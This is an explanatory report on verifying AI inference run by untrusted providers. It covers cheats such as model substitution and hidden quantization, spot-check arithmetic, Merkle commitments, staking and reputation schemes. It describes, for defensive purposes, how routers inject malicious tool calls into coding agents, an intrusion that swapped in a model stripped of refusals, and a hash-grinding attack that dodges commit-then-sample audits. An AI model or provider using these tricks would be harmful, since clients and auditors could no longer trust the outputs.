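# Spot-checks, reputation and proofs for AI inference run on untrusted hardware

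## What can go wrong when a stranger's machine runs the model

Inference means running a trained AI model to get an output. Most people and companies that use large language models leave inference to someone else. They send a request over the internet, usually through an API (an interface by which one program calls another), and get text back. Inference verification means checking whether the computation that produced the text matches what the client asked for. The provider is whoever runs the model, on hardware the client does not control. The verifier is whoever checks the provider's work, and may be the client, a paid checker, an auditor or a government.

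Bruckner (2026) points out in *One Token Is Enough* that a client requests a model by name and receives text, with nothing in the exchange to show that the named model produced it. Several businesses may also stand between a model's developer and its user. Some host open-weight models, whose parameters are public, while others resell access or forward each request to one of many hosts. Any of them can save money by doing less than the client paid for, or make a mistake that the client never notices.

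### How a model turns a request into text

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computation passes through a stack of layers, producing intermediate numbers called activations. The final output is one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

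Sampling then picks one token. Many inference engines add random noise, scaled by a setting called temperature, to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 5.0 and "Lyon" 3.5, and at temperature 1 the noise is 0.2 and 1.1. The totals are 5.2 and 4.6, so the output is "Paris", though different noise could have given "Lyon". The noise comes from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. A verifier who knows the seed can therefore work out which token the machine should have picked. At temperature zero there is no noise, so the engine always picks the token with the highest logit.

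The tokens of the request all exist at the start, so the hardware can process them in one parallel pass, called prefill. It generates the tokens of the answer one at a time, in a phase called decode, because each token depends on those before it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for checking inference, notes that prefill often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as decode. A verifier who already has the finished answer can run the request and answer together through a single prefill pass, and so needs less hardware time than the provider did.

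Quantization means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits. The rounding changes the answers slightly but can cut hardware costs a lot. The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* lists 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips as the smallest deployment for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 8-bit weights. For the later K2 Thinking, with 4-bit weights and the same maximum length of text, the *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists 8. Quantization is not dishonest in itself, and Moonshot distributes the 4-bit version, but it is dishonest for a provider to charge for one precision and serve another.

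### Why the client cannot rerun everything

A client can check a stranger's output by running every request again on a trusted machine and comparing the results. Prefill lets the second run take less machine time than the first, but the client still needs a machine that can hold the model, and a client who rents one doesn't need the stranger's. For Kimi K3, a 2026 successor of K2, one deployment recipe from NVIDIA requires 32 H200 chips. The cloud company Hyperstack got the model running in July 2026 on 32 of the older H100 chips at $64 an hour, which is about $46,000 for a thirty-day month, whether or not any requests arrive.

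A useful check must take much less work than running the model again in full. A spot-check covers only a randomly chosen part of the work, at a time the provider cannot predict. One verifier can also serve many clients, or the provider can supply evidence that takes less work to check than to produce.

### The ways to cheat, and what each one saves

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a system for proving that an API response came from the advertised configuration, catalogues the cheats that save a provider money while it still holds the real weights. There are seven kinds:

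- Serving a smaller, older or distilled model. The arithmetic per token grows roughly with the number of weights in use. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of a 70-billion-weight Llama model standing in for the 405-billion one, which cuts the arithmetic almost sixfold.
- Quantizing more heavily than advertised. This saves memory, and often time as well.
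- Skipping layers, pruning weights or using fewer experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, the experts. Using four where the design has eight halves that part of the work.
- Truncating the context. The model's attention mechanism relates each new token to the earlier ones, whose stored data takes up memory. A provider who silently drops the start of a long conversation saves on both.
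- Changing the hidden prompt or the reasoning budget. Providers often put their own instructions ahead of the user's text, and reasoning models write a long hidden working-out before the visible answer. Every hidden token costs a decode step, so a lower budget saves money with the right weights still in place.
- Accepting draft tokens without verification. In speculative decoding a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in one pass. A provider who leaves out the check pays mostly for the small model.
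- Replaying a stored answer to an identical or similar request, which saves nearly everything.

Secretly switching models can be profitable, judging by providers who do it openly. The coding-tool company Cursor has a router that sends each query to whichever model suits it best, which isn't fraud because the switching is disclosed. Early users reportedly cut their costs by 30% to 50%, according to *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

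A provider can cheat by sending only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which no single response can reveal. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for auditing text-only APIs, addresses this case. The provider saves less as the fraction shrinks. If the substitute costs a quarter as much to run and handles a tenth of the traffic, the provider saves 7.5% of the inference bill. Cai and colleagues describe a provider who recognises well-known benchmark questions and answers those with the genuine model, so a check has to look like ordinary traffic until the provider has answered. There is fairly good evidence that some sellers substitute models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of 24 endpoints from unofficial resellers failed a fingerprint test, though they do not infer intent from a mismatch.

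### Tampering with a chosen answer

Someone who cheats for profit has to do it often to make it worthwhile, which makes them easier to catch than someone who only wants to alter one particular answer.

When a model runs a coding agent, its output includes tool calls, which are instructions, such as shell commands, that software on the developer's own computer carries out. An intermediary between the developer and the model has the whole exchange in plain text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that if the intermediary changes a tool call, the agent executes the changed version with the developer's authority. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey of 428 commodity routers in which 9 injected malicious tool calls and 18 abused credentials that passed through them.

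If somebody alters a single answer, a verifier who reruns one answer in a hundred has a 1% chance of checking it. If a provider shortchanges a tenth of all requests, the same verifier will almost certainly check a bad answer within a few thousand requests. Song explicitly accepts this limit and excludes from the system's guarantee small changes made to the output after the provider has done the full computation.

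For about 53 hours in November 2026, an intruder replaced a deployment of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at the inference company Prime Intellect with a publicly available copy modified to rarely refuse requests. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, scores on two capability benchmarks did not change, but refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 98 out of 100 to 1. The provider was itself a victim and saved nothing from the swap. A client who monitored only the quality of the answers would have had no reason to suspect it, although a fingerprint of the loaded weights would have differed from that of the genuine ones.

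### Honest deployments that go wrong

The best-documented deviations look more like engineering trouble than fraud. After users complained that Kimi K2's tool calls were unreliable at some vendors, Moonshot AI began sending the same 4,000 requests to each vendor and to its own API. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports trigger similarity and schema accuracy. Trigger similarity measures how closely a vendor's deployment matches the official API in which requests lead to a tool call. It is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the vendor's calls that the official API also made) and recall (the share of the official API's calls that the vendor also made). Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls whose contents fit the required format.

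Because sampling is random, the official API does not agree perfectly even with itself. Repeated runs of the September 2025 version of K2 averaged 84% similarity, with a low of 82.71%, and Moonshot set the bar for vendors at 80%. Some of the results of 15 November 2025 were these:

| Deployment | Trigger similarity | Tool calls made | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
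| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76.00% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |

The vLLM row is a good reason not to treat the bottom rows as evidence of cheating. vLLM is free software for running models, with no profit margin to protect, and its schema accuracy was close to that of several commercial vendors. SGLang, another free engine, scored slightly lower, at 73.13%. Moonshot advised vendors to add guided encoding, which restricts the output to tokens that fit the format, so a missing software feature probably explains much of the schema gap. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes a first attempt to reproduce the official results on vLLM that fell far short, which also suggests a software problem rather than cheating. The low similarity scores at Groq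 and Nebius are harder to interpret, because quantization, a wrong template or a wrong setting could produce them, and the published figures do not distinguish between these causes.

Moonshot AI later found that misused decoding parameters, such as temperature, caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores it had heard about. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the K2.6 model in 2026, describes a broader suite of six tests. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, which is a lot of computing for a client who only wants to know whether to trust a vendor.

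Developers who serve their own models have the same trouble. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025. The first bug, which began on 5 August, initially sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a longer context. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The second bug gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

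The third bug was in the sampling step. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which was expected to make errors only among the least likely candidates. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. A workaround had hidden the fault until engineers removed that workaround in August. The error appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and even on whether debugging tools were running.

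Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could inspect. Customers had no way to test Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, though the detailed postmortem makes it easy to believe.

A second episode, in spring 2026, resembled the cheats described earlier, but without the motive to cheat. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays, and told users in a dialog box. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions, but a bug cleared it on every later turn. On 16 April it added a line to the hidden prompt that limited the text between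 tool calls to 25 words, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. The weights and the inference layer were correct throughout. Fortune (2026) still reported cancelled subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

### Four claims that a check might support

These cases went wrong in different places, so "the provider ran the model properly" is too vague to verify. It contains at least four claims.

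1. The provider used the right weights. This was false at Prime Intellect during the intrusion.
2. The provider used the right settings: precision, temperature, hidden prompt, context, reasoning budget. The 2026 changes to Claude Code belong here, as do the Kimi vendors' decoding errors.
3. The provider really generated this text that way. Anthropic's sampling bug broke this claim with the right weights loaded.
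4. The machine did nothing else.

Some verification schemes have the provider hand over a compressed record of the activations, which the verifier compares with a fresh prefill pass. Karvonen and colleagues observe that a provider could write any text at all, run the genuine model over it afterwards and hand over activations that match perfectly. The record therefore shows that the model yields these activations when given this text, which they call reconstructability, but not that the text was sampled from the model. Their own method largely prevents this by fixing the seed, which leaves very few tokens that an honest provider could have produced at each position.

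Checking answers does not support the fourth claim. A provider can serve every request faithfully and still copy the prompts for resale, or use the neighbouring chips to train an undeclared model. Song's proofs, for example, show that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which chip did what. This may not matter much to a customer who only wants good answers, but it is almost all that matters to a government that wants to know what a data centre is doing.

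None of the four means that the answer is true or safe. If a model gets a date wrong, running it faithfully still produces the wrong date. A provider that openly advertised the modified DeepSeek model and served exactly that model would pass every check here, but the model would still comply with nearly every harmful request.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

Many of the checks need the provider to fix some data now and reveal parts of it later. Providers can do this with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. The common function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Publishing a file's hash therefore commits the provider to that file's contents. If the contents are guessable, the provider mixes in a random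 value, called a salt, before hashing so that outsiders cannot find them by trial and error.

A single hash has one drawback: to check it, the verifier needs the whole file. A Merkle tree lets the provider open one piece at a time. Take four pieces of data A, B, C and D, perhaps the activations at four points in a computation, and write H for the hash function. The provider computes:

```
hA = H(A)    hB = H(B)    hC = H(C)    hD = H(D)
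hAB = H(hA, hB)           hCD = H(hC, hD)
root = H(hAB, hCD)
```

The provider publishes only the root. If the verifier then asks for C, the provider sends C, hD and hAB. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with hD to get hCD, combines that with hAB, and compares the result with the published root. A match means that C is the piece the provider committed to. A, B and D stay private. Doubling the number of pieces adds one hash to the reply, so with about a million pieces the verifier receives the piece itself and 20 hashes, which total 640 bytes.

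In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to 192 tables of activations, each with 64 rows and 4,096 columns, by hashing each table row by row. The provider can then open a single row without sending the rest.

In the protocol of *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider must commit to its data by publishing the root before the verifier picks which positions to open. If the provider could wait for the request, it could answer everyone with a cheap model and run the real one only for the checks. The commitment doesn't guarantee that the data is correct, so the verifier still has to test each piece the provider returns.

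### Who is able to check

If the model is open-weight, anyone with enough hardware can test the opened piece or rerun the answer, so the client can do it or pay someone else to. The verifier also needs the exact input and, unless the temperature is zero, the seed. Karvonen and colleagues used a temperature of zero in a small study of companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, which required no cooperation from the companies.

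With closed weights, Song notes, the client lacks the weights, the full text of the input including hidden prompts, and the seed. The client can still study the statistics of the answers, but any stronger check requires the provider to cooperate, whether through access for an auditor, a cryptographic proof or special hardware. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its secret weights. An auditor sends queries that look like any other customer's. Only after receiving the answers does the auditor reveal its identity and demand a proof that they came from the weights behind the published hash. Outsiders can't judge the model's quality from the hash alone, but it stops the provider from proving its answers against a different, cheaper model.

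## How often to check, and what penalty makes cheating unprofitable

The arithmetic of spot-checks is much the same whatever a check consists of, so we can describe any check by two numbers. Its power, β, is the chance that it flags a piece of bad work, and its false alarm rate, α, is the chance that it flags honest work. A perfect check would have β = 1 and α = 0.

### The chance of catching a cheater

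Suppose the verifier checks each task with probability q, and a cheating provider does a share s of its tasks badly. The verifier catches the provider on a given task only if the work was bad, the verifier happened to pick that task and the check worked. If these events are independent, that has probability q × s × β. The provider therefore gets through one task with probability 1 − qsβ and through n tasks with probability (1 − qsβ)^n, which leaves:

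```
chance of at least one catch in n tasks = 1 − (1 − qsβ)^n
```

With q = 1%, s = 5% and β = 1, the verifier has a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching the provider on each task, and a 95% chance of catching it within about 5,990 tasks. With β = 0.8, reaching 95% takes about 7,490 tasks. Dividing 3 by qsβ gives a quick estimate of the number of tasks needed.

Those 5,990 tasks involve only about 60 checks. The verifier needs about 60 whether the provider handles six thousand tasks a day or six million, so spot-checks add very little computation relative to a large service's total. This makes even a very weak check useful. *IMMACULATE* describes a check that exposes only 1% of bad responses but never flags a good one. If the provider cheats on a tenth of all requests, about 3,000 such checks have a 95% chance of catching it.

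Power can be low even when the verifier compares answers exactly. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) discusses volunteers who search radio telescope data for alien signals and could skip the work by always answering "no". A worker asked to run a model that screens messages could do the same. If 98% of messages are harmless, a program that always prints "harmless" is wrong only 2% of the time, so β is 0.02. The paper proposes making the worker also return a hash of all the intermediate results, which someone who only guessed the answer cannot produce.

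### Commit first, draw afterwards

The formula assumes that the provider cheats without knowing where the checks will fall, so the steps have to come in this order:

1. The provider does the work and commits to it. For a whole answer, signing and delivering it is enough. For a check inside the computation, the provider publishes a Merkle root of its records.
2. Someone other than the provider draws a random number, which determines what the verifier will check.
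3. The provider opens the chosen records, and the verifier tests them.

Fixed checks are easy to evade, however well chosen. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a selector that picks the layers of a model most worth checking, but a provider who knows the rule can tamper with any other layer without being checked. The proposed fix is to sometimes check a random set of layers instead, drawn after the provider has published its root, so that every layer has some chance of being checked. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lets clients favour the parts of a computation they care about most, which is safe as long as the provider can't learn their preferences in advance.

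Some protocols choose the checks by hashing the provider's own commitment instead of using an outside draw. This saves a round of messages, but it lets the provider make up a false record, work out which checks would follow, and try another record if those checks would expose it. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) tested this attack on the small language model GPT-2, with the computation split into chunks. When two of 25 chunks were bad and the verifier checked ten, a single draw would catch the fault 65% of the time. The attack took three attempts on average to find a draw that missed both bad chunks, at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt, so the check would not have caught a provider who used it.

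Their remedy is to take the random number from the auditor or from a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times. The auditor must first record exactly one commitment for each request, because a provider who could register many could again choose a favorable one later. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses verifiable random functions, which produce numbers that nobody can predict or choose but anyone can check afterwards. A provider can also go silent after an unlucky draw, so the penalty for a missing reply has to be as large as the penalty for a failed check.

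The sampling arithmetic also applies within a single answer. Lim and Yong split one run of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 into 163 chunks. The verifier always checks the two chunks that connect to the request and the answer, plus three drawn at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 is bad, an audit has a 3 in 161 chance, or 1.9%, of checking it, and it would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to raise that chance to 95%. The system can save work by packing twelve requests into one proof, but they share one draw, so they count as one audit.

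### Rerunning, duplicating and planting tasks

The simplest check is to rerun a task on a trusted machine. The verifier can choose the task from ordinary traffic after the answer has arrived, so the provider cannot tell beforehand which tasks will be checked. Checking 1% of tasks (q = 1%) adds at most about 1% to the provider's computing. The drawbacks are that the machine costs money and that a provider can defeat the scheme by bribing whoever runs it.

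Duplication needs a trusted machine only to settle disputes. The verifier sends the same task to several randomly chosen providers and investigates if their answers differ. If each provider is honest with probability h, Belenkiy and colleagues calculate that a cheater in a group of m gets caught with probability 1 − (1 − h)^(m−1). When h is one half, that is 50% for two providers and 87.5% for four. Every duplicated task costs m times as much. Colluding providers can agree on a wrong answer, but they succeed only if everyone chosen for the task is part of their ring. A ring that controls a tenth of the network would fill both places in a pair about 1% of the time.

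Duplication has a worse problem, which is that providers can all end up cheating without conspiring. If every other provider takes the same shortcut, a provider who does the honest work spends more and gains nothing. Belenkiy and colleagues find two Nash equilibria, in which nobody gains by changing course alone: everyone works honestly, or everyone cheats. They eliminate the second by paying a bounty to whoever exposes a wrong answer. The bounty must be at least the fee divided by the chance that the shortcut gives a wrong answer. Language models make uniform cheating easy because all the providers can download the same 4-bit copy.

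Nodes can also avoid the work by copying a neighbour's result. VeriLLM prevents this by requiring every node to commit to its result before any node reveals one. It also sends inference and verification jobs in identical formats, to stop nodes from doing one kind less carefully than the other.

Comparing duplicates is straightforward only when a task has one right answer, as *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) assumes, but a language model with random sampling can give many. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing meanings instead, for Gaia, a network of independently run models. Validators would put questions to all the nodes meant to run the same model, convert each answer into a point in space that represents its meaning, and flag the outliers. In the paper's experiment, answers from Llama 3.1 8B and two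 Gemma 2 models lay dozens of times further apart than repeated answers from one model. These models are quite different, though, so the result doesn't show that the method would catch a quantized copy of the right one. The method also depends on an honest majority, because otherwise it would flag the honest nodes as outliers.

The verifier can also plant tasks whose answers it already knows. In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, Golle and Mironov (2001) proposed using such tasks, called ringers, to stop paid participants from claiming credit for work they hadn't done. Ringers suit exhaustive searches, such as trying every possible password to find the one that produces a given hash. The verifier secretly picks a few inputs from the worker's share of the search, computes their hashes and adds these to the list of hashes to look for. If there are 20 ringers, a worker who skips a tenth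 of the search has only a 12% chance of finding them all. The verifier has to hide how many ringers there are, or the worker could stop after finding the last one. Workers who compare lists can also spot the ringers, since only the real target is on every list.

*Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) points out that ringers work only for this kind of search. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a request that the verifier has already run on a trusted copy. The verifier can compute the answer once and use it to test many providers, so each test takes little compute. But providers who pool their logs will notice that they all received the same strange request. Yuan and colleagues' test questions included who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, which a cheating node could easily learn to recognise.

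### How large the penalty must be

A verifier can catch only a small share of bad tasks if getting caught costs the cheater enough. Many networks require providers to put down a deposit, called a stake, and confiscate some or all of it when they find cheating, which is called slashing.

Say the provider earns a fee R per task and has posted a stake S. If it does a task badly it saves part of its computing cost for certain, and with probability qβ it loses both the fee and the stake. For a provider who cares only about average profit, cheating doesn't pay when:

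```
qβ(R + S) > cost saved
```

Set the fee at 1 and the saving at 0.5. With q = 1% and β = 1, R + S must exceed 50, so the stake must exceed 49 fees. A provider who cheats on every task would last 100 tasks on average, save 50 fees in that time, and then lose 50. The required stake grows quickly as checks get rarer or weaker:

| Share of tasks checked (q) | β = 1 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
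| 10% | 4 fees | 5.25 fees | 99 fees |
| 1% | 49 fees | 61.5 fees | 999 fees |
| 0.1% | 499 fees | 624 fees | 9,999 fees |

The right-hand column is the worrying one for AI. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) concludes that enforcement is hardest in networks that audit by sampling outputs, because it depends on how well the samples distinguish a cheap substitute from honest work. A mathematically strong check can still have low power if it covers only a small part of each answer. Lim and Yong calculate that when a check draws three of 161 chunks, the penalty must be about 54 times the saving from cheating if auditors check every request, and 537 times if they check a tenth of requests.

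Some versions of the inequality assume that a caught cheater doesn't keep its gain, as does *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Under this assumption, the penalty must be more than (1 − P)/P times the gain, where P is the chance of detection. When the verifier checks 10 of 200 records, this multiple is 19 for one bad record, 3.38 for five and 1.45 for ten. An inference provider who skips some computation keeps the savings even if caught, so for inference the multiple should be 1/P, which is 20 for one bad record.

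The calculation behind the 49-fee stake assumes that the network removes a provider the first time it catches it cheating. If the network settles accounts only once a day, a provider with 10,000 tasks a day could cheat on all of them and save 5,000 fees before any penalty. About 100 of those tasks would fail a check. After losing the fees for those 100, the provider would still profit unless the stake exceeded 4,900 fees. The stake therefore has to grow with the amount of work a provider can do between settlements.

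The deposit can be unpaid work instead of money. According to *Pipelined Algorithms*, Golle and Stubblebine proposed that workers leave a large number of completed but unpaid tasks with the supervisor. This helps a provider that has spare machines but no capital, though the provider has to work for a while without income.

### Proof of Sampling

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, build a protocol on this kind of inequality for a network in which strangers both run and check the models. Their version for AI inference works like this, with q for the chance of a check:

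1. The user pays a fee and sends a signed request to server A, which the network has drawn at random.
2. A returns a signed answer and its hash.
3. With probability q, the network draws a second server, B. Otherwise A collects a reward R and the round ends.
4. The user sends B the same request, and B returns its own answer and hash.
5. If the hashes match, A and B each collect R and the user gets part of the fee back.
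6. If they differ, all the nodes vote on who cheated, and a result needs two-thirds of them. A dishonest server loses its stake S, an honest one collects R, and the user gets the fee back plus a third of S.

When A answers, it doesn't know whether there will be a B, or who B will be. Zhang and Wang assume that a wrong answer never matches the answer of a server outside the cheater's ring. If so, B collects R if it does the work and loses S if it doesn't, so B should be honest whatever A has done. A can then expect B to expose any wrong answer unless B is an accomplice.

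Let r be the share of the network that colludes with A, and C the cost of doing the computation honestly. If A skips the work it saves C, and it loses R + S with probability q(1 − r). Honesty is the better choice when:

```
q > C / ((1 − r)(R + S))
```

This is the earlier condition with β replaced by the chance that B is independent. Zhang and Wang assume a reward of 1.2C, a stake of 150C and a colluding share of 10%, which gives a checking rate of 0.735%. They conclude that if all nodes are rational, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to be honest, so this small overhead prevents fraud completely and the network never needs the vote.

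The assumption about collusion has only a small effect on the required checking rate, which would rise to about 1.3% if half the network colluded with A. The assumption that independent wrong answers never match is much harder to accept. If A and B both run the same 4-bit copy with the same seed, their hashes can match without any contact between them. If B expects A to do this, B can still do the honest work, win the vote when the hashes differ, and collect R. But B can also collect R at lower cost by running the 4-bit copy too, because the hashes then match. Honesty is therefore no longer B's best choice, which brings back Belenkiy and colleagues' bad equilibrium. Their bounty would help, but here the bonus for exposing a cheat goes to the user rather than to B.

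The protocol also needs honest servers to produce identical hashes. Zhang and Wang achieve this by giving both servers the same seed and replacing the usual arithmetic with fixed-point numbers or floating-point calculations done in software. Ordinary inference engines don't produce bit-identical results on different chips, so without these changes two honest servers would often end up in a vote that could cost one of them its stake.

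### One answer that matters

Proof of Sampling's 0.735% checking rate is enough only if the cheater gains nothing beyond saving the cost of the computation. If someone will pay for a particular wrong answer, the required stake is much larger.

Suppose a provider could earn 10,000 fees by slipping a malicious command into one coding session. With a stake of 49 fees and q = 1%, the expected penalty is half a fee. The stake would have to be about a million fees to deter this. Checking every task wouldn't be enough either if the client ran the command before the check finished, because the provider would lose 50 fees and keep 10,000.

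Passed checks give little reassurance about any particular answer. If 300 random checks with β = 1 all pass, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the provider does less than 1% of its tasks badly. For a provider that has handled a million tasks, that could still mean almost 10,000 bad ones.

Belenkiy and colleagues consider malicious workers who want to spoil as many results as possible, not make a profit, and who only need to earn enough to pay their fines. If the fine is about five times what would deter a profit-seeker, such a worker can still give wrong answers on almost a fifth of its tasks, unless the network removes it.

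A client can check every important answer before acting on it and sample the rest. If 2% of answers are important, checking all of those and 1% of the others means checking about 3% of all answers. But the client has to know which answers are important, and this may not be obvious for a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands.

### False alarms add up

Repeated checks eventually flag honest providers as well as persistent cheaters. With a false-alarm rate of α = 1% per check, an honest provider passes 100 checks in a row with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. In a network of 1,000 honest providers, about 630 would therefore have at least one false alarm after 100 checks each.

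The cost to honest providers depends on the quality of the check. If the stake is just large enough to deter cheating, R + S equals the cheater's saving divided by qβ. An honest provider forfeits R + S at every false alarm, so it loses qα(R + S) per task on average, which equals the saving multiplied by α/β. The checking rate q cancels out, so checking less often doesn't reduce this loss. If the saving is half the fee, α = 1% and β = 1, the average loss is 0.5% of the fee. If β is only 0.05, the loss is 10%, which might be more than the provider's profit.

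A verifier can protect honest providers by waiting for several alarms before it acts. Suppose it waits for five alarms in 100 checks. An honest provider with α = 1% reaches five about 0.3% of the time, while a provider who cheats on 5% of tasks reaches five about 72% of the time when β = 1. But the verifier takes longer to decide, and it will miss a provider who cheats rarely.

This arithmetic assumes that false alarms are independent, and they may not be. If an honest provider's chips round numbers differently from the verifier's, the same harmless difference can trigger repeated false alarms. Rerunning the check on the verifier's machine will then repeat the mistake, so the second check should use different hardware or a different method.

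*EigenAI* (2026) describes light audits, in which a few randomly chosen nodes rerun a published answer but cannot slash. Slashing requires a formal dispute, in which a larger committee reruns the task and at least two-thirds of its members must agree that the output is wrong. Light audits therefore deter cheating only if somebody opens a dispute after a mismatch.

Networks can also take only part of a provider's stake each time they catch it cheating. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show that this weakens the deterrent over time, because each penalty shrinks the stake available for the next one, while the provider still saves the same amount on each bad task. They calculate that three existing networks pass the one-task test, yet a provider who always cheated would earn 1.5% to 8% more than an honest one.

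The extra stake needed to make cheating unprofitable can be small or large, depending on how long providers stay. Shang and colleagues consider a network that checks 1% of the time and takes 20% of a provider's stake each time it catches cheating. If a provider has a 95% chance of remaining from one day to the next, a stake 3.8% larger removes the profit from constant cheating. If the chance is 99.9%, the stake must be about three times the original, by their formula. Taking the whole stake at the first catch would also remove the profit, and in their simulations every cheating strategy then did far worse than honesty. But an honest provider would lose its whole stake to a single false alarm.

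## Turning a record of passed checks into trust

A stake deters cheating from a provider's first task, but it does not reflect the provider's past behavior. A verifier that records past checks can trust some providers more than others. Researchers worked out how to calculate this trust for volunteer computing, in which members of the public lend idle computers to scientific projects. Volunteers put down no deposit, so a project that caught a cheater could only reject the cheater's results and ban the cheater.

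### How much a clean record proves

Luis Sarmenta, a computer scientist who studied sabotage in volunteer computing, combined spot-checks with blacklisting. The project occasionally gives a machine a task and checks the result against an answer the project already has or computes itself. If the result is wrong, the project bans the machine and discards everything it has returned. Any remaining errors come from cheaters who have passed all their checks.

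Suppose a share f of the machines cheat, each on a constant share s of its tasks, and the checks never make mistakes. An honest machine always passes, while a cheater passes k checks with probability (1 − s)^k. Among the machines with k passed checks, the chance that a result is bad is therefore:

```
s × f(1 − s)^k / ((1 − f) + f(1 − s)^k)
```

The project doesn't know s, so it has to assume the worst value. Leaving out the second term below the line makes the fraction slightly larger and gives a simpler upper limit, f/(1 − f) × s(1 − s)^k. A larger s means more bad results but a smaller chance of surviving the checks. The product s(1 − s)^k is largest when s = 1/(k + 1), where it is just under 1/(ke), with e ≈ 2.718. This gives Sarmenta's bound:

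```
error rate < f/(1 − f) × 1/(ke)
```

With f = 20% and a target error rate of 0.1%, a machine must pass about 92 checks. If the project checks 5% of tasks, that takes about 1,840 tasks.

A cheater who picks the best s for 92 checks cheats on one task in 93 and has a 37% chance of passing them all. About 8.5% of the machines with this record would be cheaters, and their results are acceptable only because they cheat so rarely. A cheater who cheats on 10% of tasks is usually caught much sooner and has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of passing 92 checks.

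Because the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/k, lowering the target error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% takes ten times as many checks, spread over about 18,400 tasks. The bound also depends on a guess about f. If half the machines cheat, the 0.1% target takes 368 checks instead of 92. Weak checks also raise the number of checks needed, because a cheater who fails only a fraction β of the checks on its bad work can cheat 1/β times as often. With β = 0.05, the 92 checks become 1,840, spread over 36,800 tasks.

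Discarding old results helps a scientific project more than it helps an AI client, who can't discard an answer they have already read or code they have already run. With discarding, a cheater gets at most about 1/(qe) bad results into the final data on average, however many tasks it does, where q is the checking rate. At q = 5%, that is 7.4. Without discarding, the average is 1/q, or 20 at the same rate, including the bad result that exposes the cheater.

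### Accepting an answer when enough good records agree

Waiting for 92 passed checks is slow, and running every task on many machines takes a lot of compute. Sarmenta's credibility-based voting uses both passed checks and agreement between machines. The project estimates the chance that each result is correct, called its credibility. A result from a machine with no record has a credibility of 1 − f, and a result from a machine with k passed checks has a credibility of 1 minus the bound above. If several machines return the same answer, the project combines their credibilities and accepts the answer once the combined credibility passes a threshold.

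Take two machines with credibilities c1 and c2 that return the same answer. If wrong answers always match, either both machines are right or both are wrong, so the chance that they are right is:

```
c1c2 / (c1c2 + (1 − c1)(1 − c2))
```

With f = 20%, an answer that two newcomers agree on has a credibility of 94.1%, and it takes five newcomers to reach 99.9%. A machine that has passed six checks has a credibility of about 98.5%, so two such machines reach 99.98% if they agree. A machine that has passed 92 checks reaches 99.9% alone. The project can therefore start with a lot of duplication and reduce it as machines pass more checks. If a six-check machine and a newcomer disagree, the six-check machine's answer still has a credibility of about 94%, but this is below the threshold, so the project sends out another copy.

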